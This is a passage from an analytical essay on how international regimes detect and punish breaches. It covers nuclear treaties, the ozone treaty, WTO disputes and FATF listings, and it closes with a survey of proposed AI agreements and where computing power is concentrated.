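Andersson Sundén and colleagues found, in a database of 33 agreements, that the parties to treaties between two countries inspect each other 95% of the time. Mutual inspection removes most of the ways selective enforcement arises. The state harmed by a breach also detects it and responds, so it needs nobody else's vote and cannot leave the burden of responding to others. No ally of the accused sits on a board that could shield it. The response is also easy to choose, because the harmed state can withhold whatever the other side withheld.

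Under this arrangement, a government may still overlook its rival's breaches because it values the treaty or the talks. NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington habitually does this and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The history of the INF Treaty partly supports this. By the American account, Russia began testing a banned missile in the late 2000s, but Washington made no public accusation until 2014 and stayed in the treaty for another five years. The reason for such leniency is still unrelated to the breach, but the lenient government also bears the risk, which gives it a strong incentive to stop overlooking breaches.

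Reciprocity works only between comparable rivals, so a small country could not rely on it against the United States, however many inspections it was allowed.

### How the missile treaties ended

American officials said that Russia had flown the 9M729 cruise missile more than 500 km from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and had then fired it over shorter distances from a mobile ground launcher. Together, they said, the tests gave Russia a banned weapon. Russia replied that the missile could fly no farther than 480 km, and accused the United States of installing launchers in Romania that could fire banned missiles.

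No one had the authority to decide whether Russia's new missile violated the INF Treaty. The treaty's inspections had ended on schedule in 2001, and its joint commission could act only if both governments agreed. Much of the American evidence was secret, so other governments had to take Washington's word, sixteen years after the United States had invaded Iraq on faulty intelligence about weapons. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's canister to foreign officers. The Americans reasonably stayed away, since a parked missile reveals little about its range. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019, and sixteen days later it tested a ground-launched missile that flew more than 500 km. President Trump had also complained that China, which never joined, was free to build missiles that the treaty banned.

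A neutral panel might have persuaded more governments that Russia was at fault, as most NATO members already believed. I doubt it would have changed Russia's behaviour.

 

New START's decline was more gradual. Inspections stopped for the pandemic in March 2020, and in August 2022 Russia refused to resume them, saying that Western sanctions kept its own inspectors from travelling on equal terms. The United States denied this. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency measures, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts. President Putin pointed to Ukrainian drone attacks on Russian bomber bases, which he said the West had assisted, and asked why Russia should let Americans inspect such places. The United States called the suspension invalid and then withheld its own data and notifications. Both governments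 said they would keep to the limits on weapons. In a sense, retaliation in kind worked, since each side responded in proportion and the limits survived three more years.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The two countries had already used its one permitted extension. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Moscow had offered to keep the limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Neither side has publicly agreed to any limit since the treaty expired.

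Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping promised a dialogue on nuclear risks in the declaration they issued in Shenzhen in November 2026, but it contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). China has little reason to accept limits yet. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Equal limits would either let China build up or require the other two to make very deep cuts.

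Adding a third party would also create some of the problems that a two-country treaty avoids. If China broke a three-way treaty, Russia could leave the response to the United States and keep its good relations with Beijing. Each government would have to consider whether the third would respond to a friend's breach as firmly as to a rival's.

### One network for every signatory

The test-ban treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, forbids all nuclear explosions by anyone. Its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs the monitoring network, which will have 337 stations and laboratories when complete. According to KNDC, Kazakhstan's data centre for the network, 307 have been certified so far. The network's sensors detect ground vibrations, sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases.

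Every signatory can get the same data from the network, even if it has no satellites or seismologists. The great powers still know more because they also have their own sensors, but a small government no longer has to rely on them to learn whether a test took place. The network has an excellent record on ordinary tests. It detected all six that North Korea has declared, according to CTBTO (2026), and can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb.

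The test-ban treaty is not in force. Of the 44 countries whose ratification it requires, eight, including the United States and China, have not ratified it, and Russia has revoked its ratification. The monitoring network already operates provisionally, but on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty takes effect. Each inspection would then need approval from at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council, so an accused state could escape inspection if 22 members voted against or abstained. Under the chemical weapons ban, a requested inspection goes ahead unless members vote to stop it, so a protected state could avoid inspection much more easily under the test-ban treaty.

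### The tremors of June 2020

On 6 February 2026, the day after New START expired, the United States accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, which China denies. A US official, Christopher Yeaw, later cited a magnitude 2.75 event near China's Lop Nur test site, recorded by a station in Kazakhstan that is part of the international network. He called it "a probable explosion" and said the signals were typical of a single blast and unlike those from mining, according to the Tribune Chronicle's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

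The CTBTO confirmed that its network had recorded two very small events that day, 12 seconds apart, but both were far below the size at which it can identify a nuclear test. A 2026 preprint, *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, lists the remaining possibilities: a test too small for the network to identify, a test that CTBTO analysts missed, or no test at all. After six years without an on-site inspection, the dispute is hard to resolve objectively in either government's favour, according to PISM (2026), a Polish research institute.

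Shared data still improved the argument. The Americans relied partly on a recording that Chinese, Russian and independent scientists could examine, whereas much of the case against the 9M729 rested on secret intelligence. Outsiders could see how thin the seismic evidence was and discount the claim. They had some reason to be wary, since Trump had called in 2025 for the United States to resume testing. The official who made the accusation mentioned that announcement just beforehand, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* notes. An accusation that nobody can settle may be useful to a government that wants to test, but it may also be true.

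In September 2026, Washington set off an underground chemical explosion to improve its detection of low-yield nuclear blasts, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026). American and Chinese officials have also quietly discussed the allegation on the sidelines of other meetings.

### Three inspections or seven

A similar problem defeated an earlier attempt to ban all tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the site. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

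Suppose, as an illustration, that a country has 50 unexplained tremors in a year, ten of them secret tests, and that inspectors pick sites at random. Three inspections would have about a 50% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have about an 81% chance. If only one tremor were a test, the chances would be 6% and 14%. Real inspectors would do better because they would choose the most suspicious sites. The difference between three and seven inspections therefore mattered for catching a series of tests, but neither number was likely to catch a single test.

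Soviet officials also regarded compulsory inspections as a form of espionage. The two governments disagreed about inspection procedures as well as the number of inspections, and the treaty they signed that summer did not cover underground tests, which made up most of their later testing.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain such failures by a trade-off between transparency and security. Access that shows a state is complying also shows its rival where to strike. In their model, one state might arm in secret while another monitors it. The first state keeps a deal if being found out would cost it more than it expects to gain. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the condition is

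(*s* + *d*(1 − *s*)) × savings ≥ *s* × gain − cost

Here *s* is the chance that a secret attempt succeeds in a given period, and *d* is the chance that monitors detect an attempt that has not yet succeeded. The savings are what both sides keep by avoiding an arms race. If *s* is 0.1, the savings are 20, the gain from arming is 100 and the attempt costs 2, monitors must detect at least a third of attempts. If the gain is 200 instead, they must detect at least 89%.

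That sets a minimum level of access. The maximum is the point at which the monitoring state has learned so much that it would rather attack than keep the deal. If that point is reached when access is good enough to detect 60% of attempts, a deal is possible in the first example but not in the second. Access raises *p* by improving detection, but it can also raise *q*, the chance that a compliant state suffers anyway.

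Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, even bitter enemies could always make a deal, because nothing would stop them from allowing as much inspection as it required. They test the theory on three arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military build-up over two centuries. Between the world wars, for example, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but never armies or air forces, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would reveal how small its stockpiles were.

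The INF Treaty is their example of success. The Americans first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that these would let Soviet inspectors into the most sensitive American plants. The final treaty allowed permanent monitoring of one factory on each side. At Votkinsk, a scanner could measure a missile inside its canister well enough to tell the banned type from the permitted one, without revealing much else. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. This weakens the theory a little, because the same secrets looked less dangerous once the leadership had changed. In a 2026 book, Vaynman herself gives domestic political change a larger role in explaining when rivals make agreements.

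Equal inspections can also reveal more about one side than the other. In 1951 the CIA tried to work out whether the United States or the Soviet Union would learn more from mutual inspection, since American newspapers already published much of the kind of information the Soviet Union kept secret. If each side is allowed 18 visits, the one with more to hide will see that as a worse deal.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that neutral inspectors could report only whether a state is complying and keep everything else secret. The inspected state must then trust that none of them work for a rival, which is hard to do after the spying in Iraq. Better sensors avoid this problem. A seismometer in Kazakhstan can detect a large explosion in China without anyone entering the country, and it reveals almost nothing about where China keeps its missiles.

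## Ozone, trade and money laundering: three regimes that also judge strong states

Governments accept adverse findings more readily on refrigerants or steel tariffs than on war. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, have all dealt with breaches by powerful members. Low stakes explain part of this, since nobody expects a trade dispute to lead to a military attack. The regimes' procedures also explain part of it, and these differ mainly in what happens when members cannot agree.

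### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol, adopted in 1987, commits its 198 parties to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once used in refrigerators and insulating foam. Its obligations are openly unequal. Developing countries got an extra 10 to 15 years, and rich countries pay into a Multilateral Fund that covers the added cost of switching to other chemicals. In 2023 the parties agreed to replenish the fund with almost $1 billion, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). Unlike the nuclear powers' privileges, the developing countries' extra time had an end date. Rich countries had to give up CFCs by the start of 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

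The parties adopted an interim procedure for handling breaches in 1990 and made it permanent in 1992. The Ozone Secretariat's *Non-compliance procedure* (1998) sets out the current version:

1. Any party can send the treaty's secretariat a written complaint with supporting evidence. The secretariat can also raise a problem it notices in the data, and a government can report itself.
2. The secretariat sends a complaint to the accused government within two weeks. The government has three months to reply, and the file must normally reach a committee within six.
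3. The Implementation Committee, ten parties elected by region for two years at a time, looks for "an amicable solution". Members can serve two terms in a row at most, and none may help to write a recommendation on its own case.
4. The annual meeting of all the parties decides what to do.

The meeting works from a published list of measures. Assistance comes first, then a formal caution, and finally the suspension of rights under the treaty, such as the right to trade in the chemicals.

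Russia was the first hard case, because it had inherited a rich country's duties from the Soviet Union just as its economy was collapsing. In May 1995 it told the other parties that it could not meet the deadline for phasing out CFCs. The committee treated this as a self-report, and that December the parties acted over Russia's objections. *Compliance and Transition* (Werksman, 1996) describes the result as a stick and a carrot. Russia could export the chemicals only to certain former Soviet states, and the parties recommended that donors help it comply. *Decision VII/18* (Ozone Secretariat) made the aid depend on Russia settling any questions about its conduct with the committee.

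Russia's consumption of CFCs, weighted by the damage each chemical does to ozone, fell from 20,990 tonnes in 1995 to 12,345 in 1996, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Ten donor countries later committed $19 million, on top of $10 million from the Global Environment Facility, an international fund, to close Russia's CFC factories by 2000 (edie's *Donors commit funds to close Russia’s CFC factories*). The factories closed at the end of 2000.

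Russia couldn't use its Security Council veto here, because the decision belonged to the meeting of the parties. But Russia, though a strong state, was also very weak at the time. It needed the money and could get it only with the committee's approval. The parties were more lenient about Russia's other breaches. Werksman notes that Russia owed the Multilateral Fund more than $54 million and that the parties had taken no formal decision on the debt.

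### The CFC-11 that nobody had reported

The most serious breach since then involved China, which had received more from the fund than any other country. Every country should have stopped producing CFC-11, a gas used to expand foam, by 2010, and governments were reporting almost no production. But in May 2018, American and European scientists reported in *Nature* that the amount in the atmosphere had been falling only about half as fast since 2013 as in the decade before. They estimated that the world was emitting about 13,000 tonnes a year more than expected, probably from new production in East Asia.

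*China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) describes what followed. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, bought chemical samples from Chinese suppliers online and found CFC-11 in the mixtures that factories use to make foam. It handed out its report at a meeting of the parties that July. The Chinese delegation called the accusations baseless and the EIA's methods illegal. Four months later, China told the parties that its monitoring was "extremely weak" and described a nationwide crackdown.

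Inspectors had visited 1,172 companies. They found CFC-11 in the products of ten and uncovered two production sites with a total of 29.9 tonnes, far less than the thousands of tonnes a year that the scientists had inferred. Either the inspectors missed most of the trade or the producers stopped before they arrived, and it is unclear from China's own account which happened.

Monitoring stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan pick up air from eastern China. Their measurements showed that by 2019 CFC-11 emissions there had returned to their level before 2013, and global emissions had dropped to about 52,000 tonnes from an average of 69,000 in the previous five years, according to Science News' *A drop in CFC emissions puts the hole in the ozone layer*. *Rapid reduction in CFC-11 emissions globally and from China* (Rigby, 2021), by one of the scientists involved, reports that the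 two declines coincided. Researchers outside China thus detected the breach, and later confirmed that it had largely ended, without inspecting any Chinese factories.

In the simple model's terms, detection was good, but no finding followed. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXI/3*, adopted in 2019, the parties named no country and asked any party that learns it has exceeded its CFC-11 limit to submit an explanation. Yang concludes that China's quick and thorough response let it avoid formal attribution and penalty.

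That can be defended as the procedure working as intended, since its aim is to end breaches and this one ended. China also had reasons to act without a penalty. Japan had said that continued production in developing countries would make it harder to keep paying into the fund at the same level, and Samoa had said that breaches by large producers would waste the efforts of small island states.

Comparing China's case with Zambia's weakens the defence. In November 2025 the parties formally declared Zambia in non-compliance because it had reported using too much of a newer family of refrigerants, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). The following March Zambia explained that its officials had counted some mixtures twice, once whole and once by ingredient. The corrected figures were within the limit. China received no formal finding, even though illegal factories there had released thousands of tonnes of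 a banned gas.

The difference arises largely because almost every case begins with figures that a government itself submits. China's figures showed no problem because illegal producers do not file returns. Any party could have lodged a complaint based on the air measurements, but none did. The same rule applies to everyone, but it catches honestly reported breaches and small mistakes better than hidden production, and hidden production on a large scale needs a large industry. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation* (2025), nobody independently checks the licensing systems that are supposed to control trade in these chemicals.

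The same thing may be happening again. Atmospheric measurements imply that each year the world emits 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes more HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, than governments report or experts can account for. In November 2025 one delegation wanted scientists to explain the discrepancy in eastern China in more detail. Others objected to naming a region, and the parties removed the wording.

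China can fairly complain that it is monitored more closely than many other countries. It lies upwind of two good monitoring stations, while much of the rest of Asia, Africa and South America has none nearby, so an identical breach in another country might go unnoticed. Yang observes that China is now the primary suspect whenever irregular emissions appear. More stations would address this complaint better than softer wording. By July 2026 the Multilateral Fund had set aside $9.25 million for three pilot monitoring projects, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non‑Compliance Procedure* (2026).

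### North Korea, Israel and an empty chair

The same committee report describes two cases involving states with very different allies. North Korea exceeded its limits for hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), an older family of refrigerants, in 2021, 2023 and 2024. After several cautions, the parties suspended all trade in these chemicals with it in November 2025, the most severe measure on their list and one they had never used before. Israel reported that it had used 4.33 tonnes of HCFCs in 2024 against a limit of 1.60, and said that the armed forces and hospitals had needed them during the war. It sent a plan, used only 0.47 tonnes in 2025, and received no penalty.

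Israel's and North Korea's breaches were different, which makes the difference in their treatment look less like a double standard. Israel reported its own breach and was back within its limit a year later, whereas North Korea had broken its own plan three times and barely answered letters. Israel also went through the same steps as Tajikistan and Saint Vincent. The committee members from Lebanon and Saudi Arabia took no part in discussing Israel's case.

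North Korea's one good argument is that the procedure offers help before punishment, and UN sanctions had stopped the help. Its government says it cannot comply without the equipment it was expecting, and the secretariat has no power over the sanctions. The penalty probably has little effect, since no party had reported exporting HCFCs to North Korea after 2021. The committee is now looking for a plan that would work within the sanctions.

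The committee nearly stopped working in 2026. It cannot meet without all ten members, and in November 2025 Russia blocked Czechia's candidacy for the Eastern European seat. Five seats stayed empty until an extraordinary meeting in July 2026 filled them without a vote, with Azerbaijan taking the contested one (Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 14 July 2026* (2026)). The dispute did not concern a breach, but it showed that one state can hold up appointments, a weakness that had already disabled the World Trade Organization's appeals body.

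### Trade rulings that losers could not block

The WTO opened in 1995 and took over an older agreement, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Under the GATT, a panel of experts could rule on a dispute, but the losing government could block the ruling because it took effect only if every government agreed. Under the WTO, a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, rejects it.

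A government that thinks another has broken the rules first asks for consultations. If these fail after 60 days, it can demand a panel, usually of three people, and the accused can delay this by only one meeting. Either side could then appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, whose seven members heard cases in groups of three. The loser gets a reasonable period, often about a year, to change its policy. If it does not, the winner can ask to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs. This request also succeeds unless every WTO member rejects it, and an arbitrator caps the retaliation at the value of the trade the winner is losing.

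The dispute over bananas shows the effect of the change. In 1993 and 1994, GATT panels ruled against European rules that favoured bananas from former colonies over those from Latin America, but the Europeans blocked both rulings. Ecuador, Guatemala, Honduras, Mexico and the United States brought the complaint again under the new system, and in 1997 they won a ruling that Europe could not block. Compliance took much longer, and Europe did not agree to a final settlement until 2009.

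The United States has faced more than 150 complaints, about a quarter of the total, and the European Union more than 90. Both have often lost. In the first appeal, in 1996, judges ruled against American petrol standards that Venezuela and Brazil had challenged, and the United States changed them. In the dispute over aircraft, judges found that Europe had illegally subsidised Airbus and the United States had illegally subsidised Boeing. Arbitrators then allowed the Americans to retaliate by $7.5 billion a year and the Europeans by $4 billion.

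According to the White House's *Economic Report of the President* for 2018, the United States won about 86% of the WTO cases it brought, compared with a world average of 84%, and 25% of the cases brought against it, compared with an average of 17%. Defendants usually lose because governments tend to bring cases they expect to win. The American advantage is small enough that better lawyers could explain it, though the figures leave out complaints that weaker countries decided not to bring.

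Some of the losses changed policy. In March 2002 President Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30% on imported steel. Eight WTO members complained and won, and Europe prepared to retaliate against $2.2 billion of American goods. Bush withdrew the tariffs in December 2003, after 21 months. The United States owed no compensation for that period, however, because WTO remedies cover only the harm that continues after the deadline for complying. A government can therefore break the rules for two or three years without a penalty, provided it stops in time. Every member can do this, but large importers gain most from it.

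### Antigua's victory

Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country with fewer than 100,000 people, had built an online gambling industry. The United States prosecuted companies that took bets from Americans over the internet. Antigua complained to the WTO in 2003, arguing that the United States had opened this market in its WTO commitments.

The Appellate Body mostly agreed in 2005. It accepted that a country may restrict gambling to protect public morals. But American law seemed to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races, and the United States had not shown that it treated foreign companies the same way. The United States did not change the law, and a second panel found in 2007 that it had failed to comply. The United States then announced that it would withdraw gambling from its commitments, which WTO rules permit if the country compensates those affected. It reached agreements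 with the European Union, Japan, Canada and Australia, but not with Antigua.

Antigua asked to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year, the United States argued for $500,000, and the arbitrator allowed $21 million. Antigua buys a large share of its imports from the United States, so a tariff would have made its own food and fuel more expensive, while the lost sales would have been too small to matter to American exporters. The arbitrator therefore let Antigua suspend its protection of American copyrights and other intellectual property, up to $21 million a year. The members gave their final authorisation in January 2013, but Antigua still had not used it a decade later. Selling unlicensed American films would have risked a quarrel with the country that supplies most of its tourists.

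A smaller country that wins a trade dispute can sometimes do better. Brazil threatened similar action over American cotton subsidies, and from 2010 the United States paid $147 million a year to a Brazilian cotton fund while the subsidies continued. But Brazil is a much larger market, and the United States paid because Brazil's threat was credible.

Antigua was treated equally until the last stage. It could bring the case, the judges were impartial and Washington could not veto the ruling, but the response then depended on the strength of Antigua's own economy. As an illustration, suppose Antigua and a European complainant each have a 0.9 chance of winning a finding against the United States. If Antigua's chance of an effective response after winning is 0.05, its overall chance of getting one is 0.045. If the European complainant's chance after winning is 0.7, its overall chance is 0.63. The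 difference comes entirely from the size of the complainant. Very poor countries have mostly concluded that bringing a complaint is not worthwhile, and Bangladesh is the only least developed member that has ever brought one.

### How the appeals body stopped

WTO rulings took effect by default, but appointments to the Appellate Body needed every member's consent. The Obama administration blocked the reappointment of one judge in 2016, and the Trump administration blocked all new appointments from 2017. On 11 December 2019 only one judge was left, and at least three were needed to hear a case.

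Some of the American grievances were genuine. Appeals were supposed to take at most 90 days but often took longer, and judges had finished cases after their terms expired. Washington also argued that the judges had invented obligations that governments never negotiated, especially in a series of rulings against the American method of calculating duties on goods sold too cheaply. Other governments shared some of these complaints and offered reforms in 2019. The United States rejected the reforms as insufficient, and the Biden administration kept up the block. Whatever the merits of the complaints, one member that had lost many cases was able to stop appeals for everyone.

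The old veto then returned in another form, because a government that loses before a panel can still appeal to a body with no judges, and the ruling then never takes effect. The United States did this after losing cases over its tariffs on China and on steel. Indonesia did the same over nickel exports and India over duties on electronics, and the European Union did it once, in a case brought by Russia. The breakdown shielded any government that lost and appealed, including several that were not protected states.

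In April 2020 the European Union, China, Brazil, Canada and others set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Its members promise to send appeals against each other to arbitrators from a standing pool of ten, and to accept the result. It now covers more than fifty WTO members, counting the European Union's 27 states, and includes Japan and Britain. Its arbitrators have already ruled against a great power, deciding largely for the European Union in a patent dispute with China in July 2025. But the arrangement binds only governments that choose to join, and those most likely to defy a ruling have the least reason to do so. The United States, India and Indonesia have not joined.

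When the United States raised tariffs on nearly every trading partner in April 2025, only a few governments, including China and Canada, filed complaints. Most others negotiated directly with Washington, and their terms depended on what each could offer or threaten.

### Money laundering: everyone gets a turn

The FATF, which the G7 governments founded in 1989, has no treaty and no court. It publishes 40 recommendations on matters such as identifying bank customers and seizing criminal assets. Its 40 members and the nine regional bodies linked to it cover more than 200 countries and territories.

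The early blacklist of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) was a clear example of selective enforcement. In 2000 it named 15 places as uncooperative, including Russia, Israel, Panama and several small islands. The exercise did not apply to FATF members, so none was listed. After complaints, and pressure from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for a more cooperative approach, the FATF stopped adding names and moved to a common method.

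Since then every country has been reviewed in turn, whether or not it is under suspicion. Officials from other governments grade its laws against each of the 40 recommendations, then spend about two weeks in the country judging whether the laws work, using eleven measures. All the members discuss the report before adopting it. In the round of reviews that began in 2014, a country entered the listing process if it failed at least 20 recommendations, got the lowest mark on at least six of the eleven measures, or had another published combination of bad marks.

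The country then had a year to improve. If it had not done enough, the members could put it on the "grey list" with a plan of reforms, and remove it once a visit confirmed that the reforms had been made. A much shorter blacklist covers countries such as North Korea and Iran, and members are told to protect their banks against them.

Well-connected states have been on the grey list. Iceland, a founding member of NATO, was listed for a year from October 2019, Malta for a year from June 2021, Turkey for almost three years from October 2021, the United Arab Emirates for two years from March 2022, and South Africa from February 2023 to October 2025. Iceland, Turkey and South Africa were all members of the Financial Action Task Force, which listed them.

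The European Union's attempt to write its own list shows what happens without this procedure. In February 2019 the European Commission named 23 places, including Saudi Arabia and four American territories. Saudi Arabia and the United States protested, and the EU's governments unanimously rejected the list a month later. They said the Commission's process had not been transparent enough, which may have been true. The FATF's members, by contrast, listed Turkey and the Emirates using a method everyone had accepted before knowing which countries it would identify.

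### Does a grey listing hurt?

Banks judge business with a listed country to be riskier and charge more or leave, though the list itself imposes no penalty. Kida and Paetzold, in a 2021 IMF working paper, estimated that capital inflows fall by 7.6% of national income on average after a listing. Collin, Cook and Soramäki found in 2016 that listed countries received up to 10% fewer international payments. But Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro found in 2017 that listing had no significant effect on banking flows to offshore centres.

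The disagreement is not surprising, because listed countries often have other troubles and investors may have left before the announcement. The Emirates attracted record foreign investment while on the list. A rich financial centre can evidently absorb a listing that would hurt a poor country with two or three foreign banks, so here too the same finding has unequal consequences. In mid-2023, roughly eleven of some two dozen listed countries were African.

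African officials have long complained that the reviews penalise countries for being poor. Many of their countries lack the staff to run the system that the recommendations assume, and much of the stolen money ends up in London, Dubai or New York. The FATF partly conceded the point in October 2024. It now gives priority for scrutiny to its own members, high-income countries and those with financial sectors above $10 billion, and gives the least developed countries up to two years to improve. It expected this to halve the number of low-capacity countries under scrutiny. The change fits the purpose of the rules, since more dirty money passes through large financial centres.

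The American record is harder to defend. In 2016, reviewers gave the United States the lowest mark for failing to find out who really owns its companies, a gap that is among the most useful in the world to people hiding money. It was one of only four such marks out of 40, so the country was far from the threshold. The count ignores the size of the economy, so a gap in the United States counts the same as one in Iceland. Congress passed a law to close the ownership gap and the FATF raised the mark in 2024, but in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their owners.

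Politics also affects which countries members list and release. India's foreign minister said in 2021 that Pakistan was on the grey list thanks to Indian efforts. Pakistan had by then completed 26 of the 27 tasks in its plan, and it stayed on the list for another 16 months while it worked through a second plan. Pakistan's failures were real, but India, its rival, had helped to keep attention on them.

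Russia's treatment has not followed this method. It did fairly well in its 2019 review. In February 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine, the other members suspended its membership because the war contradicted the organisation's principles. Russia must still follow the recommendations, but it cannot attend meetings. Ukraine has repeatedly asked the members to blacklist Russia as well, citing its dealings with North Korea and Iran. They have not agreed, and press reports named China, India, Saudi Arabia and South Africa among the opponents. The suspension punished Russia for something the reviews do not measure, and the refusal to blacklist it probably owed more to its relations with other members than to its review results.

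### Who starts, who decides, and what happens by default

| | Ozone treaty | WTO | FATF |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a case | Usually a government's own data; also the secretariat or another party | A complaint by any member | A calendar that covers everyone |
| Who decides on a breach | All the parties, advised by a committee of ten | Independent panels, and formerly appeal judges | All the members, using marks from peer reviewers |
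| Does the consequence need a political vote? | Yes | No, unless everyone rejects it | For the listing, yes; for the banks' reaction, no |
| How strong states still escape | Emissions missing from the data | Appeals to an empty body; complainants too small to retaliate | Serious gaps that do not add up to a listing; friends among the members |

Of the three ways to start a review, the fixed schedule used for money laundering treats states most evenly, because no state has to accuse another and none can be left out. A WTO case depends on a complainant that can afford lawyers and does not fear the accused state. The ozone procedure could be as even-handed as the fixed schedule if someone independent measured emissions everywhere, since its secretariat can already raise a case.

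Of the three regimes, the WTO had the strongest rule for responding to violations, but the FATF's is harder to disable. A government that won a WTO case could retaliate against the United States whatever other governments thought, until Washington withheld its consent to appointments and shut down the appeals process. Nobody can stop banks from reacting to the FATF's list, because they do so for their own reasons. But their reaction is crude, and no court reviews it.

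The ozone committee's seats and the WTO's judgeships went unfilled because the drafters of both treaties let a single member block appointments, though not rulings. The United States later used sanctions against the International Criminal Court because it was not a member and could not block appointments there. Some trade lawyers argued before 2019 that the WTO's founding agreement allowed members to fill the judgeships by majority vote, much as the chemical weapons treaty's members outvoted Russia in 2018. The other governments never tried this because they had always worked by consensus, many wanted to keep their own veto, and they feared that the United States would leave.

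## How proposed AI agreements would bind, watch and punish

No international agreement in force limits how powerful an AI model can be, but researchers have drafted several that would. The only enforcement today comes from individual governments, which write their own rules, judge breaches and choose the penalties.

### Where diplomacy stands

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which governments began signing in 2024, as the first legally binding treaty on the subject. The convention requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law in their use of AI, but does not limit how powerful a model can be. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence.

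In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the first session planned for Geneva in July 2026. Both deal only with non-military AI. The Dialogue's chairs issue a non-binding summary.

China has set up its own institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, whose founding agreement 29 countries signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia among them and places the body outside the UN system. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, still attended the signing and told the conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The organisation's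 stated purpose is to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. Its most clearly defined benefit so far is Xi Jinping's offer of 5,000 training places for people from developing countries.

The United States leads a different group, Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025 with partners including Japan, South Korea and Britain. Its members promise to secure one another's supplies of minerals, chips and energy for AI. The group serves more to reduce their dependence on China than to limit what they build.

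During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, he and President Trump set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, and neither quoted passage commits its government to a limit or an inspection. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese announcement calls it AI. An incident channel could matter in a crisis even without such commitments. Washington and Moscow set up their nuclear hotline in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit their arsenals.

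Some people who build AI want governments to move faster. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American company Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him, Axios reported. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined legislation that would put outside evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Such a law would also bind companies in only one country. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had asked Washington to back an international effort instead.

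### Who holds the computing power

Any agreement would start from a very unequal distribution of computing power. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI compiled a dataset of AI supercomputers in which the United States had about 75% of the total performance and China about 15%. The dataset covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world's capacity, so these shares are rough. The gap still appears wide. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

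The supply of chips is even more concentrated, though not only in American companies. The American company Nvidia designs most AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them, and two or three companies dominate the memory they need. These 2025 figures come from the notes to *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published alongside their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. China is working on a substitute for this supply. In December 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek said that Huawei's chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of its models.

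The same rule would therefore affect countries differently. A cap on training would restrict American companies most, because they have the most computing power. A limit on the chip trade would hurt China more, because it cannot yet make enough good chips.

### Enforcement by one state at a time

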